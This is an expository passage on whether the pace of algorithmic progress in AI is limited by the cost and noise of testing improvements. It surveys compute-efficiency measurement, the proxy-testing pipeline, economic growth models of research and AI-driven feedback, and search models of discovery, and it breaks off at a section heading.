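# Whether algorithmic progress in AI is limited by the cost of searching for and evaluating improvements

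## What algorithmic progress is and how improvements are found

Developers can make an AI system more capable by using more computing power to train it, or by finding methods that get more out of the computing power they have. Gains from better methods are called algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure it as the fall over time in the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) needed to reach a given capability. The name is a little misleading, since better training data can also reduce the compute needed. By most estimates, this requirement falls severalfold each year, though the error bars are very wide.

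Forecasts of AI depend partly on what limits the pace of algorithmic progress, because anyone who expects growth in computing power to slow has to decide whether better methods would keep arriving. The limit also determines how much automating AI research would speed up algorithmic progress. A huge increase in research labour would speed it up a great deal if labour is the scarce input, but much less if laboratories lack trustworthy tests or enough computing power for experiments.

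### Compute efficiency and effective compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines compute efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. If a laboratory needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model to some score on a test, and a year later has a method that reaches the same score with 1 × 10²⁴, A has tripled. The paper's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

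The laboratory can also keep its training compute the same and get a more capable model. With the new method, 3 × 10²⁴ operations produce a model that would have required 9 × 10²⁴ under the old one. The larger number is the effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. If the laboratory also buys four times as many chips that year, its effective compute rises twelvefold, and an outsider who sees only the better model can't easily tell how much of the rise came from the chips.

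In a 2026 newsletter essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho plots capability against training compute as a line, which a better method shifts to the left. This assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, so that the saving is the same factor at every size of run, but for some methods the factor varies. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and multi-query attention, a later refinement, with no saving in training. An improvement is scale-dependent when its gain grows with training compute, and A then depends on the size of the run.

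The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance threshold. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites image-recognition work in which the time for required compute to halve differs by an order of magnitude across thresholds. The rate may also depend on the direction of comparison, because the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results need not equal the compute saved when 2024 methods reproduce 2020 results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute.

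Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), is also hard to fit to this definition. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Epoch AI's essay, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only if the compute used to train the teacher is left out. Distillation also doesn't extend a developer's best capabilities. A developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ operations does not exceed that run's capabilities by distilling from it.

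### One change on its way into a model

Researchers proposed several replacements for the residual connection in 2026. In a standard network, this connection adds each layer's output to a running total, which later layers take as input. A method called Attention Residuals replaces the plain total with a weighted one and learns the weights, so the network can draw more heavily on some earlier layers than on others.

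The idea stage takes researcher time and almost no compute. The risk is that a plausible argument for an idea is false. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained its three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, gives the example of scientific papers, which can make small models worse when used as training text, even though they seem ideal for it.

Someone then has to write the code. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. According to the interviews, the main resource that small experiments require is coding time. A bug at this stage can make a good idea look useless. One of the five also counted experiments that answer a misguided question as bugs, and thought that avoiding them would save a lot.

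The laboratory then runs a proxy test, a small-scale experiment from which it tries to predict what the change will do at full scale. Hugging Face's standard version trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens (fragments of text), once with the change and once without. Each run took eight Nvidia H100 chips about a day and a half, or some 300 GPU-hours, which is about a thousandth of the 276,480 used for the main pretraining run.

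A test's result may be wrong, because results vary with the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers, and with the choice of test questions. To save time, Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from each benchmark in these tests. For a model that gets half of them right, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and many real improvements are smaller than that. Loss is a smoother measure but can also mislead. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict, even though the model is no more capable.

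Researchers then test a promising change in runs at several sizes so that they can fit a trend. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares four designs at four model sizes, with the same training-token budget for every design at each size. To measure a new design's speed-up, the paper fits a curve to the standard design's runs and uses it to find the compute the standard design would need to reach the new design's loss. The speed-up is that compute divided by the compute the new design used, averaged over the four sizes.

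The result of this calculation depends heavily on the fitted curve. Suppose loss follows a power law, L = kC^(−α), where C is training compute and k and α are constants. If the new design has loss L′ where the old one has L, the old design needs (L/L′)^(1/α) times as much compute to catch up. To match a loss 1% lower, it needs about 21% more compute if α is 0.053, and about 7% more if α is 0.15. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) shows the effect on real runs. Its main fit gives compute gains of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 times at 100 million, 350 million and one billion parameters, while the lower exponent gives 1.5 to 2.6 times and the higher one gives only 1.15 to 1.4 times. On a second body of training text, the result for a simpler variant reversed.

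Small runs can also make a useful change look harmful. *Review Residuals* (2026) describes another replacement for the standard connection, which did worse than the standard one at 60 million parameters but better at 590 million and one billion. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change that hurts at small scale can safely be dropped, while one that helps still needs a longer test. A laboratory applying that rule at 60 million parameters would have rejected Review Residuals. The evidence is weak, because the advantage is under 1% of loss and the billion-parameter comparison uses only three seeds and falls just short of statistical significance. The method was also already ahead at one billion parameters, the size of Hugging Face's own proxy model, so the rule may hold at that size and fail at smaller ones.

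Changes that pass the earlier tests go on to a near-frontier experiment, which uses a sizeable fraction of the compute of the largest current training runs. Compute and waiting time are the main burdens at this stage, and there is seldom money for repeats. The history of Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), shows why laboratories run these experiments. *MuonAll* (2025) recounts that the team that scaled Muon up had to add weight decay, which keeps those numbers from growing too large, and adjust the size of the updates. The team then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule that compute is proportional to active parameters times tokens, this took about 3% of the compute of Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model that adopted Muon next. *Kimi K2* (2025) still reports training instabilities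 with Muon, and describes a further technique, QK-Clip, to control them.

The last step is adoption in the final training run, which produces the released model's weights. Attention Residuals reached this step in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2. That is the developer's own figure, and it combines the effects of several architectural changes and better training and data recipes, with no separate estimate for Attention Residuals. Errors at this stage waste the most compute. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that appeared only at scale, and the reset and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, about as many as 150 proxy tests.

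Some improvements take little computation to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them needed a negligible number of operations to develop. Many such methods do the same mathematics more efficiently, so engineers don't have to train a model to check that it still learns. They still need enough hardware to confirm the speed-up.

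### Scarce ideas, costly experiments, unreliable tests

People who say that algorithmic progress is hard to speed up may mean any of three things. The first is that good ideas become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones. The second is that ideas are plentiful but testing them takes too much compute. One of Forethought's interviewees described a standing backlog of experiments waiting to run. The third is that a laboratory with enough ideas and enough chips may still fail to identify the best ideas, because its tests are too noisy or their results transfer too poorly from small models to large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said, in remarks quoted in Epoch AI's essay, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

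The claims predict different results when only one input changes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A question about test quality would be worth adding. In the table, "better tests" means half the error at the same cost, and each row covers the case where only the limit it names matters.

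| Main limit | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Better tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ideas | Faster at first, but each further doubling buys less | Little gain, since few candidates deserve a run | Little gain, since there are few good candidates to find |
| Costly experiments | Little gain; the backlog grows | Close to twice as many ideas tried | A gain only if the laboratory can make its runs smaller or shorter |
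| Unreliable tests | More candidates, and more false positives among them | Some gain from repeats and larger runs | A large gain with the same people and chips |

In practice these limits probably overlap. Halving random noise by repetition takes four times as many runs, so a laboratory with noisy tests will feel short of compute. Poor transfer is worse, because no number of repeats at 60 million parameters would have shown that Review Residuals wins at a billion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes that scale-dependent improvements may look modest in small runs, which makes them hard to identify before committing substantial compute. If small tests transferred perfectly, a few hundred GPU-hours would settle most questions and the compute claim would be much weaker.

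Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations estimates the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and around half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2. First demonstrations therefore seem to need little compute, which appears to count against the compute claim. But the catalogue leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work of showing that a method survives at scale, so it doesn't show how much compute is needed to find out which results hold up.

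### A limit at the margin and a ceiling

More labour could still speed up progress even if compute is the tighter constraint today. Suppose an improvement takes five weeks of thinking and coding followed by five weeks of running experiments. Researchers who work twice as fast finish in seven and a half weeks, so the pace rises by a third. Even researchers who work a thousand times as fast must wait five weeks for the experiments to run, so the pace can never quite double. But if faster researchers use their extra time to design smaller and more informative experiments, the running time shrinks too. Labour then has diminishing returns but no fixed ceiling on how much it can raise the pace, at least until nobody can improve the experiments any further. Economists express this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. There is a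 ceiling when σ is below 1 but not when it is 1 or above.

Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much extra research labour would speed up AI progress. Asked to imagine 900 times as much labour, with compute growing as it had been, they estimated that overall progress would be about 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were. They were also asked about running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher expected this to speed up experimental work by 5%, and another expected it to make the work ten times faster. The interviews can't settle the question because they covered only five people, from the interviewers' own networks. The interviewers also asked about only one amount of labour, so the answers don't show whether adding even more would help.

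Factors other than compute could also limit algorithmic progress. In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, the economist Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results. There can also be a limit to how good a method gets, however fast research moves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double.

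The strongest version of the compute claim, made in a comment in the online discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, is that algorithmic progress will stagnate once compute does, not just that compute limits its pace. But a fixed stock of chips can still run experiments every week, so the claim also requires each new improvement to take more experimentation than the last. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents an imagined sceptic who adds that ideas get harder to find, but it concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow a feedback loop of AI-driven research until its late stages. Barnett did find that the compute behind published innovations, excluding negligible cases, grew about 2.5 times a year. Some of that growth may reflect researchers using the larger machines they had, since he also found that experiments used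 more operations where more hardware was available.

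## Models of how research effort turns into better algorithms

Economists have a standard equation for research in which every improvement makes the next one harder to find. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because earlier growth models predicted that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, and the records of industrialised countries contradicted them. Several recent papers apply the equation to AI, with compute efficiency A in the place of an economy's technology:

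dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast A is rising. On the right, R is research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI labour and experiment compute, and δ is a constant that depends on the units. The two exponents describe how research runs into diminishing returns.

### Duplicated work and harder improvements

The exponent λ measures how much is lost when people work in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The loss occurs because some teams unknowingly try the same idea and others spend time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

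The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, a research team of fixed size keeps A growing at the same percentage forever. If β is 0.5, the same team's growth rate halves by the time A quadruples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

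Many papers write φ for 1−β, so a φ of 0.5 is a β of 0.5 and a φ of −1 is a β of 2. A positive φ means that a fixed team adds more to A each year in absolute terms, but the percentage gain still shrinks for any φ below 1.

### Working out r from two growth rates

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio follows from two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues take the logarithm of the growth-rate equation:

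ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

They then ask how each side changes over time. The constant drops out, and the changes in ln R and ln A are simply the growth rates of effort and efficiency:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

Under steady growth g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and λ g_R = β g_A. The ratio g_A / g_R is therefore λ/β, which is r, the returns to research. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles every ln 2 / g_R years, and in that time A grows by a factor of 2^r.

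The growth rates have to be logarithmic. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use in their rough calculation. If efficiency rises tenfold a year while effort triples, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The published estimates they list include both rates of efficiency growth, so disagreement about efficiency growth alone can double r, even with the same measure of effort.

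The formula also assumes steady growth. If effort has recently begun to grow faster, the growth rate of A takes time to catch up, and the measured ratio comes out too low. When effort triples yearly, the equation implies that a small gap between A's actual and steady growth rates halves about every eight months if λ is 1, and about every fifteen months if λ is 0.5. This lag is a problem for estimates based on two or three years of data from an industry whose budgets have been changing so quickly.

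### What happens if effort stops rising

With R fixed, the equation has an exact solution, A = A₀(1 + βg₀t)^(1/β), where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate of A when effort stops rising. The table applies this solution to laboratories whose effort had been tripling every year. Each entry is the factor by which compute efficiency has risen since effort stopped rising.

| Years of flat effort | r = 1, λ = 1 | r = 1, λ = 0.5 | r = 2.1, λ = 1 |
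|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 21 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 14 | 50 |

In the two cases where r is 1, efficiency would have risen 243-fold over five years if effort had kept tripling, but only 6.5-fold or 14-fold if effort had stayed flat. Progress slows sharply but doesn't stop, so the equation doesn't support the strong claim that algorithmic progress would stagnate as soon as compute did. Knowing r alone also isn't enough to forecast a slowdown, because when λ is low, the earlier growth in effort was adding relatively little to progress, and less is lost when that growth ends.

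The same reasoning applies to whole economies. In the long run, economic growth equals r times the growth of research effort, which population growth eventually limits. Jones (2021) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because education and the share of resources going to research kept rising, and that growth could therefore slow markedly.

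### Diminishing returns in other fields

The main evidence that β is positive comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

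In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They estimate that it falls by about 6.8% a year for chips and 5% a year for crop yields, with a similar rate for research that reduces deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85% of the US firms they sampled, by around 10% a year on average. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two. According to EdCentral, which quotes the published paper, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

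Research productivity doesn't always decline. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a young field may get easier for a while.

The word "harder" is also disputed. A short comment in *Should-Read*, a column from the economics research organisation Equitable Growth, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If every researcher added the same absolute amount to technology each year, percentage growth would fall even though no single addition had become harder to make. Bloom and colleagues concede much of this in the working paper, saying that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For AI, the percentage benchmark seems right because each doubling of A doubles effective compute, whatever level it starts from.

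Diminishing returns are compatible with a high r. Chip density grew at about 35% a year while the effort behind it grew at about 6.8%, which makes r for Moore's Law roughly 5. Each doubling of cumulative effort produced about five doublings of density. So the finding that ideas get harder to find nearly everywhere makes a positive β likely for AI too, but it is weak evidence about whether r is above or below 1.

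### When better AI adds to research effort

The value of 1 matters because of feedback. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The chips can initially run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it needs 18. Those doublings take three months and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing.

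If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second one needs three papers and takes a month and a half. The doublings keep getting shorter, and mathematically an infinite number of them fit into eight months. The dividing line is r = 1, where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Even when r is below 1, progress can be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

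*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) derives the same threshold from the Jones equation. If AI does all the research and compute is fixed, R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation raises the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β, so growth speeds up when λ is greater than β. But A here is how efficiently chips run AI researchers, while most estimates of r come from training efficiency. The two may grow at similar rates, but this doesn't follow from the equation.

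Ord also argues that growth can accelerate without heading for infinity at a finite date. Growth heads for infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. That can't happen if each new generation of AI needs a month of training and testing before it can contribute, however large each improvement is.

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They ask when there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate of A rises as A rises, with human labour and computing power held fixed. A 1% rise in A makes further improvements harder, which lowers the growth rate by β%. It also makes AI systems more capable, which adds to research effort. If effort rises by x% as a result, the growth rate rises by λx%. Progress accelerates when λx is greater than β, or equivalently when rx is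 greater than 1.

Their version splits x into two steps, so that the condition becomes a product of three elasticities (percentage responses to a 1% change):

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of AI capabilities to compute efficiency > 1

If r is 2 and a 1% rise in A adds 0.3% to research effort through better models, the product is 0.6, and growth slows unless people and chips keep increasing. If the same rise in A adds 0.6%, the product is 1.2 and growth speeds up. In Forethought's toy model, effort rises one for one with A, so x is 1 and the product equals r. The paper's tentative calibration puts the product currently below 1 but rising.

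A laboratory that meets this condition at one point may not continue to meet it. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by a factor of ten reduces the total to 55% of what it was. Eliminating its compute use entirely reduces the total to 50%, so the gain cannot exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to verify, as in making trained models run faster, and least where verification is expensive, as in designing new architectures. If they are right, the cost of testing could determine how long a spurt lasts.

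### Cheaper AI labour and AI that can do more

Tadepalli objects to measuring research effort on a single scale. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a much better one.

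His alternative divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. AI can do some of these tasks, and people have to do the rest. Progress in AI technology raises both efficiency, which is the amount of research work a chip does on the tasks AI can already handle, and capability, which is the share of tasks AI can handle.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an acceleration, because the tasks that still need humans limit total research output. How strict the limit is depends on σ, which here measures substitution between tasks rather than between labour and compute. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of tasks, research output can never exceed 100 times what the human staff could produce alone, even if AI labour is free and unlimited. If AI can do only half the tasks, the limit is four times.

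Capability alone fails for a different reason. If a model can do more tasks but needs as much computing power for each, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work. If the chips supply AI labour worth 1,000 researchers and the laboratory employs 100 people, output can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers, even when AI can do every task.

The model therefore has two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration, and both must hold. In Tadepalli's notation, a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ%:

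- efficiency: λη/β > 1
- capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The first condition has the same form as r. The second is easier to meet when σ is high, because the tasks still left to humans then matter less. The smaller of the two returns determines whether growth eventually speeds up or slows down, so a laboratory can't make up for slow progress on one by doing better on the other.

Tadepalli's central estimates are about 1.1 for efficiency and 3.5 for capability, with wide ranges around each. Across 200,000 simulated combinations of the uncertain inputs, both conditions hold in 49%, and efficiency is the lower return in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published estimates. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The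 capability estimate seems less reliable than the efficiency estimate, because it assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and it takes the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks that the evaluation organisation METR uses to test AI systems.

This model also leaves out experiment compute, which is a more serious problem for the question of what limits algorithmic progress. Computing power only runs the AI researchers, who never have to wait for an experiment to finish. Tadepalli says so and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. The omission also affects his numbers, because he measures growth in research effort by growth in staff at AI laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. If effort tripled yearly instead, as Cunningham and colleagues assume after counting chips as well as people, the efficiency return would fall from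 1.07 to 0.84, and the first condition would no longer hold.

### One number for all research effort

Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute as one of the inputs to R. R grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of laboratory spending. The justification is that a laboratory that spends sensibly will shift money between researchers and chips until an extra dollar buys the same progress from either. The weighting is reasonable for small changes around the current mix of inputs, but much less safe for large ones, such as a thousandfold rise in AI labour on the same chips, where the answer depends on σ.

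The paper also assumes that every input faces the same diminishing returns, so it can use the history of human research to predict what AI researchers will achieve. That history is a poor guide if people and chips do different jobs. Staff and computing power have both grown quickly in recent years, so an estimate of r mostly reflects what happens when they rise together. The same r would fit a laboratory that progressed almost entirely because of extra chips and one that progressed almost entirely because of extra people, but the forecasts for the two would differ widely if only AI labour increased.

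A positive β means only that a given percentage gain takes more effort than it used to. Testing alone could cause that, even if ideas aren't running out. Suppose researchers have an endless supply of ideas, but the typical improvement shrinks from 2% to 1%. Detecting the smaller gain as reliably then takes four times as many runs. Or suppose new methods show their advantage only in larger models, so each proxy test has to be bigger than the last. In both cases β is positive, and hiring people to think of more ideas would help very little.

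Testing may also shape which improvements researchers look for. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the laboratory has more training compute. If real methods behaved like this, even a large surge of automated research would soon stop improving capability on fixed hardware.

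But past methods may help large runs most because laboratories expected to make their runs larger. A laboratory short of compute has little reason to search for a method that helps only at a scale it can't reach, and it couldn't confirm that such a method worked. Its researchers, human or automated, might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Few leading laboratories have been forced to work this way, so estimates of r from the history of AI research can't show how many improvements such a laboratory would find.

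## Models of discovery as a search with costly and noisy tests

Search models describe how researchers find improvements, whereas the Jones equation only relates progress to research effort. In these models, researchers draw candidate methods from a pool, pay to test them, and keep the best. The models treat the quality of the pool, the cost of a test and the accuracy of a test as separate quantities, so one can calculate the value of changing each.

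### The best of many candidates

In the simplest case, every test gives the true gain. Suppose the candidates' gains are normally distributed around zero. The expected gain of the best of n candidates is then about √(2 ln n) standard deviations for very large n. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives this as an upper bound, but the bound is loose for realistic numbers of candidates. For 100 candidates it is 3.0, while a more accurate formula in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) gives 2.5.

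The gain from the best of n candidates grows much faster with n if the distribution of gains has a heavy tail, meaning that very large gains are rare but not vanishingly so. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a gain exceeds x falls as x^(−a), and the best of n grows as n^(1/a). The table gives the expected gain of the best candidate as a multiple of the expected gain of the best of ten.

| Candidates tested | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, a = 2 |
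|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 31 |

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a search model to explain why research employment had risen sharply over forty years while patenting stayed roughly constant. In the model, a new technique earns a patent only if it beats every earlier one. Kortum's working paper *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) gives the derivation. After i draws, each draw is equally likely to be the best so far, so the latest one is a record with probability 1/i, whatever the distribution. The expected number of records is about 7.5 after 1,000 draws and only 9.8 after 10,000. A steady flow of improvements therefore requires research effort that grows exponentially.

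For steady percentage growth, each new record must also beat the previous one by the same percentage on average. Kortum proves that this happens only with a Pareto distribution. Each doubling of past research then multiplies productivity by 2^(1/a). This is the Jones equation with λ = 1 and β = a, so the returns to research, r, are 1/a.

Applied directly to AI, this model implies improvements far larger than most real ones. If r is about 1, as in the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, then a is also about 1, and half of all new records would at least double compute efficiency. The mismatch disappears if a training method has many parts that researchers improve separately and whose gains multiply. With 20 such parts and an a of 20 for each, r is still 1, but the average record improves its part by only about 5%.

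Steady growth is also possible without a heavy tail. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) models research as testing combinations of ingredients. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, so steady percentage growth in N produces enough draws to sustain steady growth even with an exponential tail. Jones also disputes the patent evidence, because the annual numbers of patents and academic publications have risen substantially over the long run.

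But in Jones's model researchers evaluate every recipe, which is infeasible when each test requires a training run. Twenty optional changes make about a million combinations. Testing them all at 300 GPU-hours each, the compute used for Hugging Face's proxy test, would take more than a thousand times the compute of SmolLM3's main run. In an earlier combinatorial model by the economist Martin Weitzman, which Jones discusses, possible ideas multiply so quickly that the capacity to process them limits growth.

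### Which candidate to test next

Researchers usually have some sense of how likely a candidate is to work and how much it will cost to test. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) works out the best order in which to test options that differ in these ways when the searcher will use only one.

Each option has a reservation price, z, which is the guaranteed gain that would leave the searcher indifferent about paying for the test. If delay costs nothing, z solves

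c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of the test and x is the option's unknown gain. The searcher always tests the option with the highest z next, and stops once the best gain so far exceeds the z of every untested option.

This order can start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10% a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3 against 55.9), because it doesn't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

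The reservation price depends only on the upper end of an option's distribution, so a risky option is often tested before a safer one with a better average. Expensive tests weaken this preference. If a method yields a gain R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and testing it costs c, its reservation price is z = R − c/p. Adding $1 million to the cost of a test lowers z by $2 million for a method with a 50% chance of working, and by $10 million for one with a 10% chance. As tests get more expensive, a laboratory following the rule therefore drops the methods least likely to work first.

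Weitzman acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover parallel tests, projects abandoned partway through, or results on one option that change beliefs about another. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) extends reservation prices to a large class of learning rules. For AI research, the bigger problem is probably the rule's assumption that only one option will be used in the end. That assumption suits a choice between rival replacements for the residual connection, but laboratories also combine many unrelated changes in one training run.

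### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a search in which people and AI agents look for improvements to the same algorithm. Each improvement is an apple on a tree. People can reach all the apples. Agents find apples faster for the money, but only below a certain height, where a share h of the apples hang. People and agents both search at random, and finding one apple makes the others neither easier nor harder to find. The share of apples remaining is

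h e^(−k_A x_A − k_H x_H) + (1 − h) e^(−k_H x_H)

Here x_A and x_H are spending on agents and on people, and k_A and k_H are the rates at which each yields apples. Both kinds of spending reduce the supply of low apples (the left-hand term), but only people's work reduces the supply of high apples.

Agents working alone make fast progress and then level off with a share 1−h still on the tree. People working alone start more slowly but eventually overtake them. The best plan is to spend only on agents until an extra dollar on them finds no more than an extra dollar on people, and from then on to spend only on people. Agents come first as long as hk_A exceeds k_H, and the switch comes when spending on them reaches

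x_A = (1/k_A) ln[h(k_A − k_H) / ((1 − h)k_H)]

In this model, the share of apples left at the switch depends much more on how many apples agents can reach than on how fast they find them. Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. At the switch, they have picked 89% of the apples they can reach, and 56% of all apples remain. People alone would have needed 2.7 times as much money to get that far. If the agents were another ten times faster, just over 50% would still remain. But if the original agents could reach 90% of the apples, only 11% would remain.

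After the switch, each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the agents. A new generation of AI therefore causes a one-time jump in progress, and then the old pace resumes until another generation can reach higher apples. In the models of the previous section, by contrast, better AI raises research effort for as long as it stays in use. The results differ because those models represent the state of technology with one number, whereas the apple-picking model tracks low and high apples separately. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look fairly smooth, since new AI models appear often, people also use AI as an aid, and human discoveries create new openings for agents.

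The model also predicts sharply diminishing returns to running more agents. An agent should find many improvements to an algorithm that only people have optimised, but few to one that another agent has already worked on. Cunningham and Shetty put the contribution of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, both on a loose reading of the evidence. These estimates may already be out of date, but the claim that "you can't get two weeks labor by running an agent twice" doesn't depend on them.

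In a second version, agents can improve AI itself. Each generation of agents picks every apple within reach, and once the total harvest passes a minimum, the next generation's reach rises in proportion to it. Progress sustains itself without people if b × f > 1, where b is the extra reach from each unit of harvest and f is the density of apples at the agents' current height. A sparse stretch of the tree can therefore stall progress even if many apples grow higher up.

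Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they treat progress as a matter of thinking and leave out the compute that experiments need. The cost of testing enters their model only through the shape of the tree. They draw pretraining with few low apples, arguably because learning whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They draw better prompting, which is cheap to test, with many low apples.

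One weakness of the model is that it counts an idea as low-hanging fruit if an agent can reach it, so almost any slowdown will fit the model unless someone measures reach in advance. Agents might also stop making progress while good ideas are still within reach, because the remaining gains are too small for their tests to detect.

### Telling a gain from luck

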